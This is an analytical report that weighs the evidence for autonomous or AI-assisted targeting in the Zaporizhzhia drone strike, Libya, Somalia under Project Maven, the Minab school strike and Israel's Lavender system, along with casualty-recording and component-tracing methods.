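Much of the coverage conflates three claims: that the drone flew without a pilot, that its software selected the final object, and that its software selected the people who died. There is good evidence for the first. The second is plausible but depends on what the code does, and no published evidence supports the third.

The impact doesn't show whether the second claim is true, because the drone never reached its target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It could have hit that wall whether it was diving at a propane tank or flying to the petrol station's coordinates with no ability to recognise anything.

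The crash also counts against the third claim. If the software was searching for propane tanks, it did not target Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii, who died because they were near the wall. The heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned of a "moral red line", which they defined as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* reported that experts thought the line had already been crossed and gave the Zaporizhzhia strike as its leading example, but on the published evidence the strike does not fit that definition.

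None of this makes the people who launched the drone less responsible. According to the Ukrainian account, operators sent it to this particular petrol station, in a city full of civilians, and the software at most picked an object at the station.

The claim that this strike was a "first" also needs qualifying. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The strike probably didn't cause the first deaths of any kind from autonomous drones, since Ukrainian quadcopters had reportedly killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024. CSIS's report, published before the strike, already mentioned "civilian casualties" from another Russian drone, the V2U, though that phrase can include people who were only wounded.

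### Who has examined the evidence

Ukraine is a party to the war, and its officials controlled access to the wreckage. They showed the Times reporters the wrecks of two other drones, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia module in each. According to Meduza, the wreck of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but this does not establish what software they ran.

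The accounts also differ on where the code came from. Meduza writes that the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, while Tom's Hardware refers to modules from both this attack and intact test drones. If the most informative code came from an intact drone, conclusions about the fatal drone depend on it having run the same version. No laboratory independent of the Ukrainian authorities appears to have published an examination of the code or modules.

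Ukraine has an interest in publicising American chips in Russian weapons because it wants tighter controls on the chips' sale. But it also needs to understand Russian drones correctly to stop them. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Their use of the sheets strongly suggests they believe the drones are programmed to recognise such tanks.

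The Ukrainian warnings also came before the deaths, so nobody invented the autonomous Molniya to explain the petrol station strike. On 3 July, three days before the strike, Beskrestnov wrote that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia, as Levytska (2026) reported in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*. But his early statements were partly guesswork. After finding a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, he wrote that he had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, he again pointed to the visual likeness and said of Russia's attempt to train a neural network, "I think they succeeded."

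Ukraine has fair reasons not to publish the code. Beskrestnov said that the military would look for countermeasures quietly, and a full release would show Russia what Ukraine had learned. Ukraine could still let an outside laboratory examine a copy in confidence and publish only its conclusions.

Beskrestnov reported that an autonomous Molniya shot down in July had a second detonation circuit, which destroys the drone when someone opens its top cover. It is odd to booby-trap a drone but leave its memory unencrypted, and an outside examiner would want to know why. The builders may have been in a hurry, or they may have relied on the explosive to protect the data.

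Later coverage has dropped much of the uncertainty, but it does not provide several separate confirmations of the finding. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, presents the finding as fact. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview published in October, begins by stating that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its own target, without mentioning who did the analysis. The Los Angeles Times was more careful, and wrote that AI alone "appeared" to have guided the drone to its final target. It also quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who cited the missing antenna and the target categories. Russell is an authority on AI, but he was commenting on the same evidence and had not tested the drone.

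### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A similar case in 2021 had much less evidence. That March, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on the country, reported on fighting in 2020, when forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar were retreating from Tripoli. The Panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. According to the Panel, these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

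The passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 made any particular attack, because the word "or" leaves open which weapon was used. "Remotely engaged" could also describe an attack by a drone with a human pilot. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, and the Panel did not explain how it knew which mode operators had used. It also did not attribute any specific death to a Kargu-2.

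The press noticed the passage about two months later. New Scientist's headline was that drones "may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time", which kept some of the doubt. NPR's headline described "a military drone with a mind of its own", and other outlets suggested that the drone had killed people without orders. The head of STM, the manufacturer, then said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. He had an obvious motive to say so, and the company had earlier advertised the drone's autonomy. No public evidence has since settled whether an autonomous attack took place in Libya.

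The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better than the UN Panel's because it includes the names of the dead and computers whose code others could test. The Panel's one advantage was that it belonged to neither side in the war.

### The V2U and the question of scale

Ukraine had already made a similar finding about the V2U, a small Russian attack drone. On 9 June 2025, Ukraine's defence intelligence service published details of the drone's components and wrote that the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U had a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board. It also had a downward-facing laser sensor, which may have helped it follow the terrain, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*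 (2025).

The intelligence service was more cautious about navigation, writing that the V2U "likely" compared its camera images with stored photographs of the ground, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast*. It also found a mobile data link through which a pilot could fly the drone, which Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes as two-way. The parts therefore could not show whether the software or a pilot watching the video had selected the target in any given attack.

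Later wrecks provided much stronger evidence that the V2U was autonomous. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. A single wreck would not have revealed the change. CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. However, TechRadar noted in July 2026 that no other source had yet independently confirmed Ukraine's classification of the V2U.

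A drone's behaviour in flight can be unreliable evidence of autonomy. CSIS describes seven V2U drones that, in May 2025, reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked. Confirming that they left the route would require the flight plan, which is in the drone's memory or with its operators. V2Us from that summer also had modems, so a pilot might have redirected the seven drones.

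Footage can also be evidence that a weapon was not operating autonomously. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet loitering munition, reported that Lancets had hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who looked at the footage told CSIS that the final approach looked more like human control than onboard software.

In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. She did not count drones as fully AI-enabled if they only follow a target picked by a person. She also described a Russian drone with coloured wings and a Jetson module, very probably the V2U, which Russia was launching 30 to 50 times a day in test groups of two to six. The daily figure matches a 16 May post by Beskrestnov, which Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous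 drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites.

Stepanenko's judgement was reasonable at the time, but it is probably out of date for Russia. On 29 October 2026, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that dozens of Molniyas using this technology were attacking on the Zaporizhzhia front every day, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Російські дрони зі ШІ самі знаходять цілі* and Glavcom's *Росія почала застосовувати дрони, які самі знаходять цілі*. Even two dozen a day would be about 720 a month. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, nearly all presumably with ordinary lock-on. If Beskrestnov is right, Russia's use of autonomous Molniyas has grown beyond a small trial on at least this front.

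That "if" matters because most of the public figures come from Beskrestnov himself. His "en masse" of early July also looks like an overstatement. A week later, Euromaidan Press reported that Russia was launching up to ten Molniyas of all types a day towards Zaporizhzhia. He has since told Gwara Media that Russia put AI on its cheapest drone "across the entire frontline". This claim is broader than the one about Zaporizhzhia, and published wreckage does not yet support it. There is good evidence of Ukrainian testing but less of routine use. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

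### Documenting a component and tracing its sale

Investigators who trace weapons usually ask where a part came from before they ask what it did. The best-known group is Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that sends investigators to conflict zones to document weapons, usually with permission from the forces that captured them. The investigators photograph the whole weapon and record where and when it was found and who has held it since. Then they open it and photograph each part, including the maker's name, part number, serial number and date code. They write to the manufacturer to ask who bought the part, ask that buyer the same question, and continue until the records stop or someone declines to answer.

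Date codes are useful even when a company doesn't reply. In January 2024, the organisation's investigators examined a North Korean missile that had hit Kharkiv in Ukraine and documented about 290 foreign electronic components. They concluded from the production dates that the missile was assembled no earlier than March 2023. Ukrainian intelligence has published similar evidence about a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. The Insider reports that markings on the missile's Jetson Orin module date it to March 2025, well after Western countries restricted exports to Russia, so the module did not come from a stockpile built up before the restrictions.

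Small recording errors can prevent investigators from tracing a component. Euromaidan Press and Militarnyi identify the Chinese circuit board in the V2U as the Leetop A203, while Long War Journal and CSIS identify it as the A603. If an investigator asked Leetop about the wrong model, the company could truthfully answer that no such sale had taken place. A clear photograph of the board's label would establish which model it is.

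A rifle is easier to trace than a computer module because it normally has a serial number stamped into the metal, and a legal export needs a licence that names the recipient. Nvidia sells Jetson modules as consumer products, some starting at $249, and many resellers offer them second-hand. The company told Tom's Hardware that the modules are not available in Russia but that it cannot track them after sale. Tom's Hardware also reports that US export controls cover the powerful AI chips in data centres but not small modules like these, so there may be no licence to look up.

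The nationality of a component is also easy to misread. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that US-based companies had made more than half of them and Chinese companies less than 9%. The Insider cites a Ukrainian estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. These findings are compatible because CSIS classified parts by the company that designed and branded them, while the Ukrainian estimate concerns the route they took. Neither finding shows that an American company knowingly sold anything to Russia.

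### Why software is harder to trace

Software often has no sale to trace. CSIS reports that the V2U runs a trained version of YOLOv5, which anyone can download for free. The publishers of YOLOv5 could not tell which of their users had put it in a drone. Training such a program for targeting produces a large file of numbers, which has no serial number and need not record who made it or which pictures they used.

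Copied files are also easy to change, by accident or on purpose. A careful examiner therefore copies the whole memory before switching on the drone's computer, and records a hash, a short code calculated from the data that changes if anything in the data does. Anyone who later receives the copy can recalculate the hash to check that the data is the same. This does not rule out tampering before the first copy, so the examiner also needs to know who held the drone between the crash site and the laboratory. Beskrestnov has asked people who find Russian drones to report them to him or to military commanders, which is sensible in a war but means that one side controls the early record of who held the drone.

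The best test of the Zaporizhzhia claim would be to run the recovered software. An examiner could feed it video of the approach to the petrol station and check whether it marks the propane tanks and sends a command to dive. They could then remove the tanks from the video, or add people, and see what changes. If the software commanded a dive at the tanks rather than at a fixed point on the map, that would be strong evidence that it could select the object. If it also commanded dives at people, the examiner would need to reconsider the claim about human targets. To connect the result to the fatal strike of 6 July, the examiner would still need the memory from the drone used in it, including its settings and any surviving flight log.

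## Casualty records and the role of AI in a strike

A decision-support system leaves no trace in the wreckage, so casualty recorders start by documenting who died in each strike. They then look for official statements about how the army found its targets, or compare the deaths before and after the army adopted the software.

### How Airwars builds a file

Airwars' researchers search local-language news and social media every day for claims that a foreign army has killed or injured civilians. They archive every report permanently, give each incident its own file and code, and put allegations to the army concerned where they can. Airwars' *Methodology* lists sources including news agencies, residents' groups on Facebook, pages that commemorate the dead and occasionally propaganda from armed groups, which Airwars marks as such. For Somalia, The War Horse adds official US statements and internal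 military documents that journalists obtained through records requests.

The researchers then locate the strike as precisely as the evidence allows. They call a location "exact" only if pictures show the damage there. A report that names a well-known school is not enough, because the bomb may have fallen next to it.

Each file gives a minimum and a maximum number of civilian deaths. The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the Iraqi student, shows how the two can differ. Most sources, including people Airwars interviewed, said he and another man, Sattar al-Jughaifi, did not belong to any armed group, but one Facebook post listed both as "martyrs" of a militia brigade. Airwars therefore included them in the maximum but not the minimum. The Pentagon later sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

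Airwars also grades each incident.

| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | An army has accepted that it killed or injured civilians |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report harm, and a strike nearby on that date is likely or confirmed |
| Weak | Only one source reports harm, though often with pictures or details of the victims |
| Contested | Sources blame different forces |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, another force was probably responsible, or the incident probably harmed no civilians |
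| No civilian harm reported | Sources allege a strike but no harm to civilians |

"Confirmed" records an admission, so the evidence isn't necessarily stronger than in a "fair" case. An incident with 20 witnesses and a video stays at "fair" as long as the army denies it. Airwars uses the last grade mainly for US counter-terrorism strikes away from regular battlefields, and without it nobody could calculate what share of those strikes harmed civilians.

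All the grades are provisional. Airwars asks readers and relatives to send corrections, and acknowledges that it often cannot verify claims further. Armies could check claims more easily, but they have often not tried very hard. In Responsible Statecraft (2022), Airwars described how the US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria handled 70 cases. The coalition began with a list of yes-or-no questions. A single "no" made an allegation "non-credible", and the coalition went beyond this list in only seven of the 70 cases. A finding of "non-credible" from that process is therefore weak evidence that no civilians died.

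### El Burr, April 2018

On 1 April 2018, a US drone attacked a vehicle near El Burr, a town in central Somalia. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced the next day that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians.

Local reports contradicted this and each other. Airwars lists 25 sources in its file on the strike. One news site reported that a woman had died, but dated the strike to 2 April. The armed group al-Shabaab named two local elders among the dead. Two Somali intelligence officials told the Associated Press that the vehicle had carried senior al-Shabaab figures and that a woman was among those killed.

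AFRICOM dismissed the allegations because its intelligence indicated that everyone in the vehicle was an adult man. About a week later, one of its subordinate units received new information, investigated, and concluded that the strike had killed a woman and a child. The unit did not properly report this to headquarters, according to AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command commander-directed review reveals civilian casualties* (2019), and senior officers later told Congress that US forces had caused no civilian casualties in Africa. The finding emerged only after AFRICOM's commander ordered a review of strikes in Somalia, partly because Amnesty International and Congress kept asking about civilian deaths. On 5 April 2019, AFRICOM admitted the two deaths, its first such admission in 12 years of operations in Somalia.

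The admission showed that the people who had reported a woman's death at the time were right. It did not confirm an earlier judgement by Airwars, because Airwars released its Somalia data only in February 2020 (The Intercept, 2020) and the first grade in its file is "confirmed". The file still gives a range of two to four deaths because the US accepted only the woman and child, and the status of the two elders remains in dispute.

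The Intercept later obtained the military's investigation of the strike under the Freedom of Information Act. It was the first such document about a US drone strike in Africa to become public, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). The Americans had watched live video and noted each time an "adult male" got in or out of the vehicle, but they missed a four-year-old girl. After the first missile, they saw what they took to be one "survivor" running away and fired again. The Mail & Guardian reports that two people, Luul and Mariam, were running away.

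By then, Project Maven had reportedly been in Somalia for about four months. These accounts describe mistakes made by people watching a screen, but they don't show whether Maven's software had drawn anyone's attention to the vehicle. Ordinary press reports are unlikely to answer that question if an investigation file this detailed doesn't.

### The Somalia study

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a study of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the arrival to December 2017, based on Katrina Manson's book on the program. Maven's computer vision software went to Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

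The study's figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the full article. The deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
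| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Deaths rose 3.16-fold because the number of strikes rose 2.39-fold and deaths per strike rose 1.32-fold (the product differs slightly due to rounding). If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians (153 × 0.39). The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

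Deaths per strike rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians, not because those strikes became deadlier. Before Maven, one in seven of 64 strikes harmed civilians, which is about nine strikes, with roughly 2.7 deaths each. After Maven, one in five of 153 strikes did, which is about 31, with roughly 2.5 deaths each.

### Why the rise does not show that AI caused harm

The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the technology. Earlier in 2017, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military also used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more mistakes, even without new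 software.

Maven may well have contributed to the number of strikes too. Its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks on them, so if it worked, one would expect a rise like the one from 64 strikes to 153. But looser rules would also lead to more strikes, and the totals are not enough to distinguish the two effects.

Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. The software could have flagged most of the targets or only a handful, and the Pentagon rarely says. Shabibi acknowledges that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". The Intercept's headline pairs the arrival of AI with the rise in deaths, which encourages readers to infer a link that the article doesn't claim.

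The numbers are also small. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap as large as the one between nine of 64 strikes and 31 of 153 would still appear by chance more than one time in four. Deaths per strike are even more sensitive to chance, since a single strike that killed 19 people would account for the entire rise.

It is also uncertain how many of the strikes were American. AFRICOM declared 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. From the Trenches World Report's *US Launches Airstrike in Somalia During Helicopter Raid Against al-Shabaab* gives 63 for 2019, citing a count by Antiwar.com. That makes 110 for 2018 and 2019, compared with Airwars' 153 for nearly the same period. The difference may include both covert US strikes and attacks by other countries. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* explains that broad criteria catch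 strikes that the US has tried to pass off as someone else's, but can also lead trackers to attribute other parties' strikes to the US. The official figures still confirm that US strikes increased.

Airwars needs to explain a discrepancy in the death counts. Common Dreams gives Airwars' total for US strikes in Somalia since 2007 as 92 to 167 civilians killed. The study's minimums for its two periods add up to 104, more than the minimum for the whole time since 2007, though they cover only four of those years. The published total might leave out weakly sourced incidents that the study includes, or Airwars might have revised its files. If the study used a broader set of incidents, it should state this, because the sourcing of weak cases could easily differ between the two periods.

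### What the study does test

Supporters of military AI often argue that it will protect civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) makes this case. It analysed thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out how civilians come to harm, so that engineers could build tools for those problems. In one incident, a pilot associated information about a threat with the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces, a mistake that software could plausibly catch.

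Deaths per strike in Somalia rose by about a third. If Maven had made strikes there much safer, deaths per strike should have fallen unless something else pushed them up. The rise counts against any claim that Somalia was an early success for AI in protecting civilians, and Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence of reduced harm is fair.

The loosened rules also weaken this conclusion. Maven might have prevented some deaths while the new rules caused more, and the totals would still have risen. The study therefore does not rule out a benefit, though it finds no evidence of one. It also tests only Maven as it was from 2017 to 2019, when its purpose was to find targets. Software that checks for civilians before a strike might do better.

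The early software's poor accuracy is another reason to doubt the protective claim. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first models' detection accuracy in new terrain was sometimes below 10%. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because the training footage came from there. But Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, which suggests that the military was more willing to try unproven software there.

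Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply contains no casualty figures. The company or the Pentagon could support the claim by publishing rates of civilian harm for strikes with and without Maven.

### The school in Minab

Unlike the Somalia data, the strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 concerns a single attack that outside investigators have examined closely. They have a good explanation of how the school could have ended up on a target list. Satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show the building fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was once inside the compound but was walled off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s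 AI targeting push* (2026). Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media. An analyst who looked it up should have been able to learn that it was a school.

The number of deaths is less certain.

| Source | Reported deaths in Minab |
|---|---|
| Albergotti, for Semafor | more than 150 |
| OECD incident entry | more than 160 |
| Military Times | at least 168 |
| Lawfare | at least 175 |
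| Foreign Policy in Focus | 155 to more than 175 |

More than 100 of the dead were under 12. Foreign Policy in Focus attributes its whole range to Iranian authorities, and Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials, so the figures probably don't come from five separate counts. The lower figures may be older. A careful monitor would publish the range with a date for each figure and treat Lawfare as repeating a count unless it names a separate source.

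People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings told CNN that the strike resulted from outdated information. US Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school. Foreign Policy in Focus, writing before any final public conclusion, also reported that the initial inquiry found US forces likely responsible. Neither account establishes what Maven did. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon what role Maven played and whether a person had checked the target.

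Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. According to them, the compound would have been a "deliberate target" on a list that analysts had built over decades, and reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If the reviewers had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare new and old satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

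This account is plausible and fits what Amnesty found about the wall, but it is partly a reconstruction from normal practice by people who may not have seen the file. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the attack was "almost definitely" a strike on given coordinates, though he had no inside knowledge.

The phrase "humans, not AI" is also misleading, because both could have contributed to the strike. The compound had been known for years, so Maven probably didn't discover it, but it could have taken the old entry from the list, ranked it and passed it on for attack faster than reviewers could check it. Foreign Policy in Focus reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If so, it very likely supported this one too, though "supported" could mean anything from recommending the target to displaying it on a map.

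The pace of US strikes in Iran makes it more plausible that targets were poorly checked. Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University, noted that the US-led coalition against Islamic State hit about 2,000 targets in its first six months, while the US reportedly hit the same number in Iran in four days, a rate about 45 times as high. She also cautioned that analysts could have chosen the targets long before the strikes, according to Mail.ru, which relays her comments from the Financial Times.

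Another entry in the OECD's incident database, *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), states that an AI "target recognition error" reportedly led to the deaths. That would mean software misidentified the school. The available reporting instead suggests that the cause was an outdated record, so researchers who use this database to count AI accidents should not count Minab as a recognition error.

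Lawfare argues that the real fault is a flawed process for selecting targets, and that the role of AI is the wrong thing to focus on. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent another such strike, but people writing rules about AI need to know whether the software introduced the error, spread it or had nothing to do with it, because each would call for a different rule.

### When the army does not know, or does not tell

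Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI was used in the strike that killed al-Rawi. This is more troubling than a refusal to comment because, if true, the military cannot learn from its software's mistakes. The official record is also vague on simpler points. In December 2024 the US admitted two civilian deaths from that night, but according to another version of the Airwars file, the report did not specify whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria.

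Confirmation that a strike involved AI would not establish what the AI did or how much of the harm resulted from it. Schuyler Moore, the official who disclosed Maven's role in the strikes, told The National (2024) that the software helped find potential targets but did not verify them, and that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end". An "AI-assisted" strike could be one in which software marked a building that analysts then studied for weeks, or one in which a tired officer approved a box on a screen. In al-Qaim, where al-Rawi died, armed groups reportedly stored weapons in the neighbourhood, and US forces attributed some of the damage to a secondary explosion. An investigator would have to separate the effects of the target choice from those of the stored weapons.

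The US military has released less information about its strikes in Somalia as their number has grown. AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to From the Trenches World Report's *US Announces a Series of Airstrikes in Somalia*. The same article counts at least 124 US strikes there that year, roughly double the 2019 figure. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* reports that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress confirmed 153 civilian deaths worldwide in 2025, all from three strikes in Yemen. The Pentagon report therefore confirmed none in Somalia, and it was prepared without site visits or interviews.

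This affects Airwars' grades because an incident can become "confirmed" only if an army accepts responsibility. If AFRICOM no longer publishes assessments, new cases in Somalia will probably stay at "fair" or below, however good the evidence, unless the Pentagon acknowledges them some other way. Working out who carried out a strike will also be harder. A suspected airstrike in Puntland, in the north-east, killed three children and a pregnant woman on 21 May 2026. The US bombs that region, but the United Arab Emirates sometimes does too, and AFRICOM announced no strikes between 6 May and 14 June.

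### What armies would have to disclose

The most useful disclosure would be a list of strikes showing the date, the location, and whether software first suggested the target, ranked it or checked it. The military could release the list after a delay and leave out how the software works. Casualty recorders could then match the list to their records and compare strikes with and without AI that took place under the same rules and in the same months.

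Some of the records may already exist. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said in 2025 that the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If that label stayed with a target through to the strike report, Central Command could look up whether AI played a role in a future strike. The label would have to carry over automatically, because Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Whitworth.

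A label would establish that AI was involved in a strike, but not that it caused a death. To establish the cause, investigators would need the software's version, its output for the target, and its tested accuracy in similar terrain. They would also need to know what the person who approved the strike saw and how long they had to decide. The Pentagon could collect this information by adding a few questions about software to its civilian-harm assessments.

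A statistical comparison would still require far more strikes than Somalia provides. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the share of harmful strikes from 20% to 14%, researchers would need about 600 strikes with AI and 600 without. The war in Iran had more than enough strikes in total, but if Maven supported almost all of them, there are hardly any strikes without AI to use for comparison. The Pentagon could partly solve this by publishing the date each unit received the software, so that researchers could compare units that had it with units still waiting for it.

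## Testimony and leaked documents

Until armies publish records of that kind, the best evidence of how they use targeting software comes from people who have worked with it. An officer who approved targets can describe what he checked, how long it took and what error rate his commanders accepted. Contracts and wreckage contain none of this, and an army's written rules may differ from what its officers do. Leaked documents are useful because they were not written for the public. But readers will find both kinds of evidence hard to check, because the sources usually stay anonymous and only the reporters see the full documents.

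### Six officers on Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation of Lavender, the Israeli army's program for marking people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation, *Lavender* (2024), relies on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

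Some of the main claims have fewer than six sources. Four officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One senior officer, whom the article calls B., described this as a peak, because the total depended on the score at which the army counted someone as a militant. He said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. The 37,000 were possible targets, and the article does not report how many of them the army attacked.

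The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from B., who spent that time confirming that the target was a man, because the army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake. Approving a strike also required an estimate of the civilian harm. The 20-second check could not catch what B. called the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

The 10% error rate reportedly comes from a test in which intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, and found it correct in 90% of cases. About two weeks into the war, the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but the error rate probably rose when officers lowered the required score, because a lower score brings in people who resemble known militants less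 closely.

It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. They checked the sample for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its armed wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, more than 10% of the people marked were not fighters.

The officers' accounts conflict on timing. One of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped it mainly to save bombs. Yet the blanket approval came about two weeks into the war, and another source said the army put everyone marked by Lavender into its tracking software a few weeks later. If E. is right, few strikes on junior militants can have followed the approval. The officers may have served in different units, but the number of deaths involving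 Lavender depends heavily on whose account is more accurate.

### The army's denial and the evidence against it

The Guardian also published the story, based on accounts that +972 had shared with it (Fortune, 2024). In its reply to the newspaper, the Israeli army (IDF) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This statement about the rules does not necessarily contradict the officers, who described what they did.

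The army also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a machine that detects "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said it had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders during the fighting of May 2021. +972 and Local Call obtained the slides and footage of the lecture.

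Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) analyses a February 2023 presentation by the same official, very probably the same lecture. The organisation concluded that the machine was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, and identified the method as "positive unlabeled learning". A program trained this way receives examples of known militants and data on a much larger group whose status is unconfirmed, then looks for people in that group who resemble the known militants.

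Since none of these people are confirmed civilians, the developers can't calculate from the training data how often the program marks civilians by mistake. They have to investigate a sample of the people it marks, which is what the officers said the army did. This makes the officers' account of the test more plausible, though it does not confirm the 90% figure.

A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who became head of Unit 8200 that year, describes a similar "target machine". He suggests the machine could raise a person's score for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. Both Sariel and the lecturer said people would make the final decision, so neither supports the claim that officers rubber-stamped the results.

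Other insiders have since supported part of the story. *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, reports that separate conversations with sources confirmed the wide use of Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy in Gaza. Where's Daddy alerts officers when a marked person enters a location, often the family home. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the army uses a tool that does this, but did not confirm how it works.

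| Claim about Lavender | Source in the investigation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It scores people by their likeness to known militants | The officers | The 2023 lecture, and a similar design in Sariel's book |
| The army used it widely in Gaza | The officers | Sources interviewed for the London Review of Books |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | Not in the lecture or book; the army denied having such a kill list |
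| An officer spent about 20 seconds on a target | B. | Not in the lecture or book; the army says it requires an independent examination |
| About 10% of those marked were errors | B. and other officers | Not in the lecture or book; the army has not published the sample |

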